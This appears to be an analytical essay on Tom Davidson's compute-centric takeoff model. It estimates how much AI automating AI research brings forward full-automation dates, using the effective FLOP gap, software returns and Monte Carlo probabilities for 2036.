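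A deeper problem is that computation for experiments grew throughout the periods these data cover, so some of the progress attributed to researchers in these estimates may be due to better chips. If image classifiers would have improved only half as much with a fixed supply of chips, the raw figure of 2.9 becomes 1.45. A comparison of chess programs from 1998 and 2021 gives mixed evidence on whether better hardware made new algorithms more valuable. The newer program needed about 100 times less computation to match the older one at a low level of computation, and about 500 times less at a high level. By that measure better hardware did make the new algorithms more valuable, but the gap in playing strength was slightly larger at the low level.

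Later work has not settled the matter. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives separate estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. The ranges are wide and include values above and below 1, which the post attributes to poor measures of both research effort and progress. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, are more confident that returns could be high enough for AI research to accelerate itself. On this evidence 1.25 is a reasonable central value, but a forecast that needs software returns to be above 1 depends on a poorly measured quantity.

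### When progress could accelerate by itself

The value of 1 matters because, once AI does all the software research, doubling the efficiency of algorithms doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. Before then, better algorithms only partly expand the research workforce.

Suppose 1,000 AI researchers take a year to double cumulative research input. The next doubling takes twice as much work. If r is above 1, efficiency more than doubled during that first year, so more than 2,000 researchers are now available and they finish in under a year. Each doubling of research input is then faster than the last, even without new chips. If r is 1.25, each doubling of efficiency takes 13% less time than the one before. If r is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as long as the one before, so progress slows.

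Software can still improve a great deal while its progress slows. In an example from the *Takeoff speeds report*, the fastest doubling takes a week and each later one takes twice as long as the one before, yet software improves another sixteenfold in the next 30 weeks. Davidson put the chance of self-sustaining acceleration at about 65% and expected it to last for two or three orders of magnitude. He started at about 50%, counting only algorithms that run existing AI more efficiently. He then raised the estimate to 85% to allow for more capable AI, and lowered it again to account for limits on experiments and hardware.

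Software progress is much harder to sustain with partial automation. In the model without bottlenecks, with chips and human effort fixed, progress sustains itself only if r multiplied by the automated share is above 1. If r is 1.25, AI must do more than 80% of the research. With bottlenecks, no fixed share is enough, because the multiplier has an upper limit.

Self-sustaining acceleration therefore has little effect on the date of full automation in the best-guess run. It starts when AI does nearly all the research, and by then AI can do nearly everything else. If doing all the research took a third of the effective compute needed for all cognitive tasks, the remaining gap would be half an order of magnitude, or about a year of growth at the pace human investment sustains. Closing that gap instantly would save at most that year. The acceleration matters far more after full automation. Davidson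 expects AI that greatly surpasses people at almost every cognitive task to follow within a year of AI that can match them.

The exception is if AI research is much easier to automate than other work. Some of the Monte Carlo simulations assume this, and in them AI may already do most AI research when it can do only 20% of the tasks in the wider economy. Software progress could then start to speed itself up with most of the progress toward full automation still to come, and the date of full automation could shift by years depending on whether returns were above or below 1.

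## How early partial automation begins

AI-assisted research has longer to speed up AI progress if AI that can do part of the work arrives well before AI that can do all of it. In the Full Takeoff Model, the length of this interval depends on the effective FLOP gap. In the best-guess run, automating 20% of cognitive tasks requires 10^32 effective FLOP and automating all of them requires 10^36, a gap of four orders of magnitude. The *Takeoff speeds report* ranks the gap second, after the training requirement, among inputs that are both important and very uncertain.

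AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks would be worth about $10 trillion a year, since the world economy produces about $100 trillion and roughly half of that goes to workers. Davidson calls the choice of 20% fairly arbitrary. A few isolated successes, such as self-driving cars, could account for 5%, and at 50% AI might already be transforming the economy.

### Why a wider gap brings full automation sooner

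If the training requirement for full automation stays at 10^36, a wider gap makes early automation more likely, even though AI has further to go from its first large uses to the last task. Widening the gap lowers the 20% threshold, so useful AI arrives earlier and speeds up research for more of the remaining distance.

Epoch's code spaces the other thresholds in proportion to the gap. The table shows results for three gaps, all with a training requirement of 10^36. The last two rows were calculated from the model's assumptions, not simulated.

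| | Gap of 2 orders of magnitude | Gap of 4 (best guess) | Gap of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective FLOP for 6% of tasks | 10^33.3 | 10^30.7 | 10^28.0 |
| Effective FLOP for 20% of tasks | 10^34 | 10^32 | 10^30 |
| Effective FLOP for 50% of tasks | 10^34.9 | 10^33.7 | 10^32.6 |
| Share of tasks AI can do at 10^33 | almost none | 38% | 56% |
| Years from 20% to 100% if only human investment grows | 2.5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |

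When the largest training run reaches 10^33 effective FLOP, AI contributes almost nothing to research if the gap is two orders of magnitude. If the gap is four, AI does 38% of tasks and multiplies research input by 1.6 to 4.1. If the gap is six, the multiplier is 2.3 to about 12. All three cases still need a thousandfold increase in effective compute, but progress is much faster with a gap of six.

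Davidson found that automation, including its effect on the wider economy, makes the crossing from 20% to 100% about 2.5 times as fast. If that ratio held for every gap, this speedup would bring full automation forward by about 1.5 years with a gap of two orders of magnitude, 4.5 years with a gap of four and 7.5 years with a gap of six. The ratio probably varies with the gap, so these figures are only rough.

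The result depends on holding the training requirement fixed. In Davidson's harder case, which also raises that requirement, full automation comes later despite the wider gap. If the later tasks are hard to automate because they depend closely on human work, that dependence probably also makes human tasks a tighter bottleneck on research. In the playground, a wider gap combined with tighter bottlenecks and no allowance for thinking time can give a later date for full automation than the default settings do.

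Part of the effect comes from the spacing rule in the code. Suppose someone concludes that the hardest tasks need 10^39 effective FLOP but still thinks 20% of tasks need 10^32. The gap widens to seven orders of magnitude, and the code lowers the threshold for 5% of tasks by a factor of about 12, even though nothing about the easy tasks has changed. The investment that follows early automation then arrives more than two years sooner. Forecasters who change the gap should check whether the new thresholds for early tasks are believable.

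### Evidence for a gap of one to eight orders of magnitude

Existing AI sets an upper limit on the gap. The largest training run Davidson considered was almost twelve orders of magnitude below 10^36. He also judged that a run about 300 times larger would still not produce AI that could readily do 20% of tasks, which lowers the limit to nine orders of magnitude.

The *Takeoff speeds report* gives a rougher check based on revenue. Every two years, the value AI added was roughly doubling and the largest training runs were growing tenfold. If AI in 2022 could add $500 billion a year, or 1% of the value of cognitive work, reaching 20% would take more than four doublings, and therefore over four orders of magnitude more training compute. That puts the 20% threshold above 3 × 10^28 FLOP and the gap below about 7.5 orders of magnitude.

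Within these limits, the same report draws on several kinds of evidence and rates each from 1 to 5 for how much weight it deserves.

| Evidence | Gap it points to, in orders of magnitude | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Differences in training compute between kinds of task | Above 3, best guess 5, possibly 8 | 4 |
| Improvement with training compute within one kind of task | Above 4, best guess 5 | 3 |
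| How long a task takes to give useful feedback | Above 5 | 2 |
| Brain size across animal species | Best guess 3, possibly 1 | 2 |
| Brain size and IQ among people | Best guess 2 to 3, possibly 0.5 | 3 |
| Difficulty of automating parts of jobs | Narrower than otherwise | 4 |

The scaling of language models supports a fairly wide gap. Lukas Finnveden extrapolated the scores of OpenAI's GPT models on a range of tests and found that the easiest test would pass 90% with four or five orders of magnitude less training compute than the hardest. Davidson reduced this estimate to three because newer training methods make better use of compute, then added two because paid work varies more than language tests do. He also noted that GPT-3 took about 2.5 orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-2, and guessed that two further improvements of that size would take AI from a fifth of language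 tasks to all of them, a gap of five orders of magnitude.

Some skills also take far more computation to learn than others. AlphaStar, a system that learned to play the video game StarCraft II partly by trial and error, was about as large as GPT-1 but took roughly 10,000 times as much computation to train. If automating some jobs requires AI trained like AlphaStar and automating others requires only a language model, the training computation could differ by a factor of at least 10,000.

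Evidence from brain size suggests a narrower gap. Davidson estimated from studies of brain volume and IQ that a 10% larger brain adds about 4.5 IQ points. Making a brain ten times larger takes about 24 successive increases of 10%, which would add about 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to one of 155. An AI model ten times larger needs about 100 times as much training compute, which suggests a gap of two orders of magnitude. The extrapolation goes far beyond the differences between real human brains. It also doesn't account for how uneven AI's abilities are, since even a calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which someone with an IQ of 45 cannot do mentally.

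The difficulty of automating parts of jobs also narrows the gap. An AI that can write a presentation from a plan saves little time if someone first has to put the plan into a special format. In Davidson's illustration, the economy has 100 basic tasks, each job uses 90 of them, and AI can't help with a job until it can do 80 of those 90. If AI learns the tasks in random order, it can't help with a typical job until it can do about 89 of the 100, and complete automation follows soon after.

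Davidson's best guess of four orders of magnitude for the gap is a compromise between these estimates. He lowers it to two or three if full automation needs only 10^30 effective FLOP to train, and raises it to five or six if it needs 10^38 or more. The median gap in the standard Monte Carlo is lower, at 3.3, because Davidson rejected combinations in which AI would already have automated too much. Simulations that reach full automation by 2036 tend to have low training requirements, so they probably also have narrower gaps than the best-guess run, which would give the feedback less time to act.

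### The reviewer's objections

*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* rates the problems with this evidence as severe. The reviewer defines the gap as the difference in training compute between the useful tasks that are easiest and hardest for AI relative to people. How quickly AI improves at a single task is weak evidence of the gap's size. AI had already gone from beginner to better than any human in some fields while barely starting in others.

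Estimates based on a single task, such as Go, can be too high or too low. Davidson estimated that AI needs one to three orders of magnitude more training compute to get from an intermediate amateur's level to that of the world's best player. Only the strongest players earn a living from the game, so the economically relevant range is less than half as wide. But even the full range doesn't account for differences between tasks, such as playing Go and managing a building site. The reviewer recommended dropping most of the single-task evidence.

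Davidson also averaged estimates that are minimums. If one argument shows that the gap is at least two orders of magnitude and another shows that it is at least five, the gap is at least five, not the average of three and a half. The reviewer regarded the estimates from brain size and from language tests as minimums. Some differences may also add up. If language tasks span four orders of magnitude and training by trial and error adds another four, the easiest language task and the hardest trial-and-error task could be eight orders of magnitude apart.

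The objection to averaging is logically correct, and it supports a gap wider than four. Without the single-task evidence, the highest minimum in Davidson's table is five, from the argument about feedback. That argument compares tasks where AI learns from seconds of experience with tasks where it must act for months before anyone can tell how well it did. Davidson gave it little weight because he doubted the concept was useful. The next highest minimum is three, from comparisons between kinds of task, and the difficulty of automating parts of jobs still lowers the estimate. A gap of five or six is therefore easy to defend, but the evidence does not rule out four.

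The reviewer thought new techniques, such as prompting a language model to reason step by step, might bring full automation within the decade. This forecast did not depend on a wide gap between partial and full automation. The reviewer also doubted that the compute-centric model could represent such sudden advances. If they occur, AI could go from partial to full automation before partial automation has had much time to speed up research.

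### Research tasks come first

The model assumes that research tasks need slightly less training compute than tasks in the general economy. If they need a third as much effective compute, then with the best-guess gap, AI that can do 20% of the economy's tasks can do about 28% of research tasks. The research multiplier would be between 1.4 and 2.7, compared with 1.25 to 1.95 if AI could do only 20% of research tasks. For AI to do 40% of research tasks at that point, as in Davidson's example, those tasks would have to need about a fourteenth as much effective compute as the economy's tasks.

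In the median result of the standard Monte Carlo, AI that could automate 20% of research tasks comes 4.3 years before AI that could automate all of them, compared with 2.9 years for tasks in the general economy. With the lower training requirement, the intervals shrink to 3.7 years for research and 1.7 years for the general economy. The shorter intervals leave less time for AI-assisted research to speed up progress, but the earlier start in research makes up for part of the lost time.

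*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* gives several reasons to expect early automation of AI research. Computers can check much code automatically, which provides almost unlimited training data, and standard tests make progress fairly easy to measure. The work needs few robots, and AI companies have the skill and the incentive to reorganize their own jobs. But research also requires deep understanding and creativity, which AI might master late. Since these points can apply to different tasks, automated coding could start the feedback early while the difficulty of choosing what to investigate keeps the multiplier low for years.

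### The jump in investment

In the model, investment speeds up once AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, which Davidson values at about $3 trillion a year. When he wrote, annual investment in AI software and hardware was only tens of billions of dollars, so he expected companies and governments to increase it as fast as the supply of people and chips allowed.

Davidson based the new growth rates on other periods of rapid expansion. For hardware research, he chose 17% a year after looking at American space research, which grew by 36% a year from a small base between 1954 and 1966, and at the chip designer Nvidia, whose research spending grew by 19% a year between 2016 and 2021. Countries in the Second World War expanded munitions output by 20% to 45% a year in most cases, but chips are harder to make, so he chose 22% for chip production. The *Takeoff speeds report* describes such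 figures as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". The model also leaves out any sudden one-time increase in hardware research spending, and Davidson thought this omission might make it too slow.

The quickest effect comes from using more of the world's existing chips in a single training run. Davidson estimated that by 2030 developers could still increase the largest run by one to two orders of magnitude this way. If the gap is two orders of magnitude, that could close at least half of it without any new research.

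The jump makes it harder to measure the research feedback by changing the gap, because a wider gap lowers the 6% threshold as well as the 20% one, so investors also respond earlier. Some of the three-year shift for each two orders of magnitude would therefore remain even if AI did no research. The two effects also reinforce each other, because developers devote much more computing power to running AI researchers after the jump.

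Davidson does not model why companies invest, and he describes his treatment of the jump in investment as "hacky". He thought impressive demonstrations would probably persuade investors well before AI was producing trillions of dollars a year. If investment accelerates before the 6% threshold, full automation comes sooner, but for reasons that do not depend on AI doing research.

### Delays in putting AI to work

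The model leaves out deployment delays. Any real delay would postpone the help that partial automation gives to research, and so postpone full automation.

Davidson expects only short delays in adopting AI for AI research and chip production, because neither deals directly with the public and so he expects fewer regulations and less resistance from customers who distrust AI. This is a good reason to expect AI companies to adopt AI sooner than hospitals or schools. It does not account for the time a company needs to reorganise its own work, and Davidson's definition of a task that AI can "readily" do allows up to a year for that. His overall estimate of takeoff is about 30% longer than in the simulations, to allow for slow adoption within AI research, the time people take to change tasks and the extra work of developing AI, such as gathering data.

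He also expected longer delays for weak AI than for strong AI, which would bring the first large uses of AI closer to full automation. He partly allowed for this by choosing a narrower gap. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* disputes using a narrower gap in place of a delay, because both may shorten takeoff but progress along the way can look completely different.

A one-year delay in putting AI to use reduces the research speedup slightly at first and much more later. Suppose AI can do 20% of tasks and effective compute is growing by half an order of magnitude a year. With the best-guess gap, the year-old AI in use does about 14% of tasks, so the minimum research multiplier falls from 1.25 to 1.16. Later, when AI can do 78% of tasks and effective compute is growing by two orders of magnitude a year, year-old AI can do only 38%, and the minimum multiplier falls from 4.6 to 1.6.

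The reviewer made the same point about the extreme case in which software progress keeps accelerating by itself. Growth cannot become arbitrarily fast if each improvement takes a fixed time to contribute to the next, so the delay would have to shrink towards zero. Davidson thinks better AI may shorten delays, but the reviewer wanted an explicit argument for this or a model that includes delays. A constant delay of a few months would barely change the modest early speedup, but it would slow the rapid acceleration in the model just before full automation.

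## Full-automation dates when the feedback is weakened or removed

In the best-guess run of the Full Takeoff Model, full automation comes in 2044. If AI did no work in AI research or the wider economy, the date would be about 2050 or 2051. If automation sped up progress half as strongly, it would be about 2046. These are estimates based on Davidson's published figures, which give the length of takeoff without automation but not the year it ends.

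### What "removing the feedback" can mean

AI that does part of the world's work brings full automation closer in several ways, which the slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* list as separate chains. In one, better AI has more economic impact and so attracts investment. In another, it speeds up hardware research, which makes computation cheaper. A forecast "without the feedback" could remove one chain or all of them, and the date depends on which are removed.

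In the broadest version, developers still train better AI, but nobody uses it to automate any work. Davidson compares this to a world in which people use AI systems only for demonstrations. Investors still respond to the demonstrations, so spending on researchers, chips and training runs accelerates.

A narrower version removes automation only from AI research. AI still does other jobs and speeds up economic growth, which pays for larger training runs, but people do all the work of improving AI. Only this version isolates the research feedback. In a footnote in the copy of his report on Open Philanthropy's website, Davidson writes that AI might have large economic effects without being useful for AI research, and that this could delay full automation beyond 2060. He does not estimate a date for this case.

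Automation could also stop at a fixed level, with AI keeping the tasks it already does but taking over no others. When Davidson wrote, AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks, so stopping there would be practically the same as no automation. Stopping at 20% would keep a one-time gain in research speed.

Finally, AI could do its share of the work without attracting extra money. Spending would then keep growing at the rates Davidson assumes for the years before the world "wakes up" to AI's potential.

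| What is removed | What remains | Davidson's figures |
|---|---|---|
| All automation | Faster growth in human investment | Takeoff of 12 years (full model) or 8 years (toy model); a delay of about 6 years |
| Automation of AI research | Faster economic growth and investment | None |
| Automation beyond a fixed level | A one-time speedup | None |
| Extra investment | Automation of research and the economy | None for this case; faster growth in training budgets is worth about 2 years |

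All the figures for the effect of automation therefore come from removing it completely. They are an upper limit on the research feedback's contribution, because they also include the help AI gives by enlarging the economy.

### Twelve years without automation, five with it

Davidson first estimated takeoff length with a toy model that includes only human investment. In that model, the effective compute of the largest training run grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year while developers use a rising fraction of the world's chips, and by about 0.4 a year after that. The rising fraction provides one of the four orders of magnitude between automating 20% and 100% of tasks. Software, hardware and chip production supply the other three in about eight years.

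With the same best-guess inputs and no automation, the crossing takes about 12 years in the Full Takeoff Model, and effective compute grows by an average of a third of an order of magnitude a year. The model includes complications that the toy model leaves out, such as the time new chips take to add to the world's existing stock. Adding automation cuts the crossing to about five years, making it about 2.4 times as fast.

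This saving is the difference between the 12-year and five-year figures, the only two that come from the same model with the same inputs. Davidson's summary table lists eight years for the toy model without automation, five for the full model's best guess and three for the Monte Carlo median. Subtracting five from eight understates the saving, because those two figures come from different models. The three-year median reflects other changes besides automation, including a narrower effective FLOP gap.

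Davidson argues that decades are unlikely to pass between AI worth trillions of dollars a year and AI that can do everything, unless full automation has an extremely high training requirement. This conclusion holds even without automation, because growing human investment alone closes the best-guess gap in 12 years and, at the same pace, would close a gap of six orders of magnitude in 18. Automation shortens the transition from a decade or more to a few years.

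### A date without automation

In the best-guess run, AI can readily automate 20% of tasks in about 2039, five years before full automation. Replacing those five years with the 12-year figure gives one estimate of the full-automation date, about 2051. The true date would be slightly later, because the 20% threshold would come after 2039 without the small boost from AI that does less than 20% of tasks.

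Davidson compares his forecast with Bio Anchors, a 2020 forecast that includes no help from earlier AI. He attributes about six years of the difference to AI systems that speed up software and hardware research and enlarge the economy before full automation. Adding six years to 2044 gives 2050 as another estimate.

The table shows Davidson's dates for both models. The last column is a rough estimate, not a result from either model. It assumes that human investment always takes three years to add an order of magnitude and that automation always makes the crossing 2.4 times as fast.

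| Training requirement (FLOP) | Effective FLOP gap, in orders of magnitude | Bio Anchors | Full Takeoff Model | Full Takeoff Model without automation (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 3 | 2043 | 2038 | 2043 |
| 10^36 | 4 | 2050 | 2044 | 2051 |
| 10^39 | 6 | 2062 | 2050 | about 2060 |

Davidson lists the differences between the two models as five, six and eight years. The first two match his dates, but 2050 is 12 years before 2062, not eight, so at least one of the numbers in the last row is wrong. The 2062 date looks right. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, effective compute in Bio Anchors eventually grows by 0.26 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, the three orders of magnitude between the second and third rows take about 11.5 years, close to the 12 years between 2050 and 2062. The error is more likely in the eight or the 2050.

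The Bio Anchors dates are close to the estimates without automation, but they come from a different model. Bio Anchors forecasts transformative AI, which Davidson assumes takes a tenth of the effective compute that full automation does. At Bio Anchors' growth rates, the tenfold increase would take three or four years, which moves its middle date to 2053 or 2054. Training budgets also grow faster in Davidson's model, even without automation, and he estimates that this makes the date about two years earlier. Together, these adjustments give 2051 or 2052. They roughly cancel out, so the unadjusted Bio Anchors date is a reasonable substitute for a run without automation.

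Partial automation has the largest effect when full automation is hardest to reach, bringing it forward by about ten years in the hardest case and about five in the easiest. Davidson says this is why his work made him think full automation by 2060 is more likely. Even if automating the last tasks needs an enormous training run, AI that notably speeds up research might need a far smaller one, and could help automate the remaining tasks. He thinks avoiding full automation until after 2060 probably requires both a high training requirement for full automation and a narrow gap between that requirement and the one for AI that notably speeds up research. All three cases reach full automation after 2036 even with partial automation, so any effect on the probability for 2036 has to come from simulations with faster progress.

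Neither of Epoch AI's guides to the model lists a run with automation switched off, so neither directly gives the full-automation date for that case. The model's website lists four reports, including a "timelines analysis" that compares several scenarios. The instructions for the code describe nine scenarios, which combine conservative, best-guess and aggressive inputs with short, medium and long timelines. Davidson's 12-year figure implies that someone ran the model without automation, but he reports only the length of takeoff.

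### Removing only the research feedback

The simplified version of Davidson's model, which has no bottlenecks between tasks, gives a rough idea of how much of the saving comes from research. Suppose AI does a share x of all tasks and effective compute grows by 100% a year. AI's work in the economy then adds x × 50 percentage points to the yearly growth of spending on chips. Its work in software research adds x × 100 points to the growth of research input, which, at Davidson's returns of 1.25, eventually adds x × 125 points to the growth of algorithmic efficiency.

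If software research and the economy were the only routes, the economy would account for 50 out of 175 points, or 29%. Hardware research adds x × 70 points to its own input and, with returns of 5.2, eventually adds x × 364 points to the growth of FLOP per dollar. Including hardware research reduces the economy's share to 9%. But hardware research responds slowly, so over a takeoff of a few years the economy's share is probably closer to 29% than to 9%.

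On these figures, research accounts for 71% to 91% of the six or seven years that automation saves. Removing automation from research alone would therefore delay full automation by four to six years, to between 2048 and 2050. The later part of that range is more likely because the loops reinforce each other. Economic growth pays for larger training runs, but these produce less of a speedup if the resulting AI can't do research.

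If automation stopped at 20% of tasks, most of the time saved would still be lost, because the research speedup would fade. The one-time software gain would bring full automation forward by only about three to nine months, and hardware research would slowly add to this gain as the extra work accumulated.

### A weaker feedback

Most critics expect AI to speed up research by less than Davidson assumes, rather than not at all. A simple formula shows how the date changes between full strength and none. Let p be the share of the gap, in orders of magnitude, that the largest training run has already crossed since AI could do 20% of tasks. Suppose progress speeds up as p rises:

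speed = speed from human investment alone / (1 − p)^k

The exponent k is the strength of the feedback. At k = 0, AI makes no difference. At k = 1, progress is twice as fast when half the gap remains and four times as fast when a quarter remains. The time each small step takes is proportional to (1 − p)^k, and adding up the steps from p = 0 to p = 1 gives

years to cross the gap = years from human investment alone / (k + 1)

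To turn 12 years into five, k + 1 must be 2.4, so k is 1.4. The table shows full-automation dates at other feedback strengths if AI that can do 20% of tasks still arrives in 2039. Like the last column of the previous table, these dates are estimates, not results from runs of Davidson's model.

| Strength of the feedback | k | Years from 20% to 100% of tasks | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double | 2.8 | 3.2 | 2042 |
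| As in the best-guess run | 1.4 | 5.0 | 2044 |
| Three quarters | 1.05 | 5.9 | 2045 |
| Half | 0.7 | 7.1 | 2046 |
| One quarter | 0.35 | 8.9 | 2048 |
| None | 0 | 12.0 | 2051 |

Halving the feedback delays full automation by about two years, and removing the remaining half delays it by another five. A sceptic who thinks the feedback is half as strong as Davidson assumes should therefore push the date back by only about two years. The date would get close to 2051 only if AI contributed almost nothing to research, even when it could do most of the tasks.

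The two-year delay changes little under a similar formula in Open Philanthropy's copy of the report. In this formula, speed is inversely proportional to the distance left, which starts at 1, when AI can do nothing, and falls to 0 at full automation. Davidson was struck by how closely his simulations matched it. The last 80% takes 0.8 units of time without automation and 0.8²/2, or 0.32, with it, which is 2.5 times as fast. Unlike in the formula above, AI has already raised the speed by a quarter when it can do 20% of tasks. Fitting an exponent to the 12-year and five-year figures this way gives about 0.94 instead of 1.4, but halving the exponent gives a crossing of 7.3 years, almost the same as before.

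One reason the feedback might be about half as strong is that experiments need computation. If researchers and computation have equal weight and combine with ρ = 0, a fourfold increase in research labour only doubles the pace of progress. Taking the square root of the multiplier in this way halves k. If computation has a weight of two thirds, k falls to a third of its original value, the crossing takes about 8.2 years and full automation comes in 2047.

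Both calculations probably overstate the delay. They apply the limit to everything AI does, although experiments on AI algorithms slow only software research. The Full Takeoff Model also assumes that software research needs some computation, so the five-year figure already includes part of this limit. A critic who accepts Davidson's other inputs would struggle to justify a date much later than 2047 from experiments alone.

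In the formula, most of the time saved by automation comes in the second half of the gap. Without automation, each half takes six years. At k = 1.4, the first half takes about four years and the second about one. The first half, during which AI goes from doing 20% of tasks to a little over half, therefore accounts for only two of the seven years saved. Evidence that AI speeds up research moderately while doing a minority of the tasks directly supports those two years. The other five depend on the speedup continuing to grow as AI takes over the harder tasks.

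Users of the playground can weaken the feedback but can't remove it cleanly. Tighter bottlenecks between tasks lower the maximum research multiplier but not the minimum. A narrower gap also delays the jump in investment.

### Which inputs move the date most

Davidson and Epoch tested how much each input mattered by moving it from its conservative to its aggressive value while holding the others at their best guesses. The training requirement mattered most for takeoff length, followed by the effective FLOP gap, the penalty for duplicated research and the returns to software research. The next three were how much easier AI research is to automate than other work, how much the remaining human tasks slow research, and how far longer thinking time can replace training.

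Epoch's code ranks inputs by their effect on takeoff length, so this ranking does not carry over to the date of full automation. An "aggressive" value is one that makes takeoff faster. The gap is the second most important input for takeoff length, but with the training requirement fixed, a narrower gap shortens takeoff and delays full automation. A lower training requirement also shortens takeoff, but it makes full automation arrive earlier.

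Davidson gives separate estimates of how several changes affect the date. The table compares them with the estimates for automation.

| Change to the best-guess run | Shift in the date of full automation |
|---|---|
| Training requirement of 10^33 FLOP and a gap of 3 orders of magnitude | 6 years earlier |
| Longer thinking time can replace some training | About 5 years earlier |
| Software returns of 2.5 instead of 1.25 | About 3 years earlier |
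| Feedback half as strong (estimate) | About 2 years later |
| No automation of research (estimate) | 4 to 6 years later |
| Training requirement of 10^39 FLOP and a gap of 6 orders of magnitude | 6 years later |
| No automation at all (estimate) | 6 to 7 years later |

Removing automation delays full automation about as much as raising its training requirement a thousandfold, at least if the gap widens along with the requirement. Automation is therefore one of the most important parts of the model, even though the input for bottlenecks between research tasks ranks only sixth. That input changes how much AI helps at each stage, but AI still helps considerably when the input is set to its conservative value.

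The shifts in the table can't simply be added together. If the training requirement is only 10^33 and the gap is three orders of magnitude, AI has less remaining progress to speed up, so removing automation delays the full-automation date by about five years instead of seven. Higher software returns lengthen the delay, because each software research task that AI takes over then produces more progress. The best-guess difference of six or seven years applies only to the best-guess inputs, so anyone who changes several inputs at once needs to rerun the model with and without automation.

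## How much of the 2036 probability comes from the feedback

About 29% of the simulations in the standard Monte Carlo reach full automation by the start of 2036. Without the research feedback, the figure would probably be about 21% (plausible range 15% to 24%). The feedback therefore accounts for a little under a third of the probability, or only about a tenth with the lower training requirement. These estimates come from the published dates, because Davidson gives no distribution with the feedback switched off.

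### Why the median is not enough

Removing the feedback lowers the probability for 2036 only if some simulations that now reach full automation before 2036 would reach it after that year. The median depends instead on the simulations that get there around 2043.

The feedback's effect on the median date doesn't determine its effect on the 2036 probability. Suppose the feedback saved ten years in every simulation that reaches full automation after 2040 and none in the others. Removing it would move the median from 2043 to 2053 but leave the 2036 probability at 29%. If it instead saved five years in every simulation that finishes before 2036, and only in those, removing it would halve the 2036 probability and leave the median at 2043.

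When every simulation slips by the same number of years, the loss is easy to calculate:

probability lost = share of simulations that now finish between (2036 − delay) and 2036

In the standard version, about 3% of simulations finish in each of the years just before 2036, so each year of delay lowers the probability by about three percentage points. With the lower training requirement, each of the first two years of delay also lowers it by about three points. Each further year lowers it by about six, because many more of those simulations finish before late 2033. The table applies this formula to the published dates, using linear interpolation between them.

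| Delay to every simulation | Standard: probability by 2036 | Share of the 29% lost | Lower training requirement: probability by 2036 | Share of the 57% lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | – | 57% | – |
| 1 year | 27% | 10% | 54% | 5% |
| 2 years | 24% | 19% | 51% | 10% |
| 3 years | 21% | 29% | 46% | 19% |
| 4 years | 18% | 40% | 40% | 29% |
| 5 years | 15% | 51% | 34% | 40% |
| 6 years | 11% | 62% | 28% | 50% |

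The feedback's share of the 2036 probability depends on how much later the simulations that finish in the early 2030s would finish without it. Davidson's estimate that automation saves about six years is for the best-guess run, which finishes in 2044. If the same six years applied to the earlier simulations, the feedback would account for more than half of the 2036 probability.

### The delay for simulations that finish early

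AI has less time to help with research in simulations that reach full automation early. The *Monte Carlo analysis* page gives the dates by which 10%, 20% and 50% of simulations pass each milestone.

| Share of simulations | AI could automate 20% of research tasks | AI could automate 20% of tasks in the economy | Full automation | Years from 20% of the economy to full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
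| 10% | 2026.8 | 2027.7 | 2029.6 | 1.9 |
| 20% | 2028.9 | 2030.0 | 2032.7 | 2.7 |
| 50% | 2036.7 | 2038.3 | 2043.3 | 5.0 |

Each column ranks the simulations separately, so a row does not describe a single simulation. The last column still approximates the average interval at each point, but it may exceed the typical interval because a minority of slow simulations pull the average up. Across all simulations, the mean takeoff length is 5.1 years and the median is 2.9.

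In the best-guess run, automation makes the crossing about 2.4 times as fast, so it saves 1.4 years for every year the crossing takes with automation. At that ratio, automation saves 2.7 years in simulations that finish in 2029 and 3.8 years in those that finish in 2032. Research accounts for roughly 71% to 91% of the saving, and the economy for the rest. Without the research feedback, a simulation that now finishes in late 2032 would finish about three years later, around the start of 2036. Most simulations that now finish later than that would miss the deadline. The probability of full automation by 2036 would therefore be 20% or 21%, almost the same as if every simulation were delayed by three years.

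The ratio of 2.4 may be too high for these simulations. Those that finish before 2036 mostly have low training requirements. According to Davidson, low requirements shorten the crossing whether or not AI does any research, because the effective FLOP gap tends to be narrower and because developers are still using a small fraction of the world's chips for their largest training run when the crossing begins. They can therefore cross much of the gap just by using more chips. In 2023, Davidson thought this fraction could grow by three or four orders of magnitude, but he expected room for only one or two by 2030.

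Davidson's method of sampling the parameters strengthens this effect. He made investment tend to grow faster in simulations with low training requirements, reasoning that spending can grow more quickly from a lower base. At the extreme, if full automation needs less than 10^28 FLOP, it could come so soon that the world lacks the chips to run enough AI researchers to speed up research much. All this would bring the delay down towards two years.

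On the other hand, simulations that finish early do so because their parameters favour early automation, and some of those parameters also make the feedback stronger. Examples are high software returns and AI research that is much easier to automate than other work, which Davidson names as one of the main causes of crossings that take less than a year. When AI research is that much easier to automate, AI is already speeding it up before AI can do 20% of the economy's tasks. The interval in the last column of the table does not include that speed-up. At the 10% and 20% points, AI could automate 20% of research tasks about a year before it could automate 20% of the economy. Counting this earlier speed-up, and allowing for stronger feedback than in the best-guess run, could raise the delay to about five years.

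The best single estimate of the delay is three years, with a reasonable range of two to five. That range implies that the feedback accounts for between a fifth and a half of the 29% probability. The upper end is unlikely because it requires the feedback to be unusually strong in the early simulations and spending to contribute little, whereas Davidson linked low training requirements to fast investment.

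With the lower training requirement, the median crossing takes 1.7 years instead of 2.9. Reducing the delay in the same proportion gives about two years, with a range of one to three. A two-year delay lowers the probability of full automation by 2036 from 57% to 51%, and the range of delays gives 54% to 46%. These estimates use straight lines between the published dates, which probably understates the loss because it creates a sudden drop at 2033.7, within the period that matters, in the number of simulations finishing each year. With a smooth curve, a two-year delay would lower the probability by about eight percentage points instead of six. Even so, the feedback matters proportionately less here than in the standard version, because many of these simulations would reach full automation by 2036 without it.

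### What a rerun would need

Measuring the feedback's contribution directly requires two Monte Carlo runs that use the same parameter draws, one with the feedback and one without. The analyst could then count the draws that reach full automation by 2036 only with the feedback. With 10,000 draws, the standard error on a probability of 29% would be only about half a percentage point.

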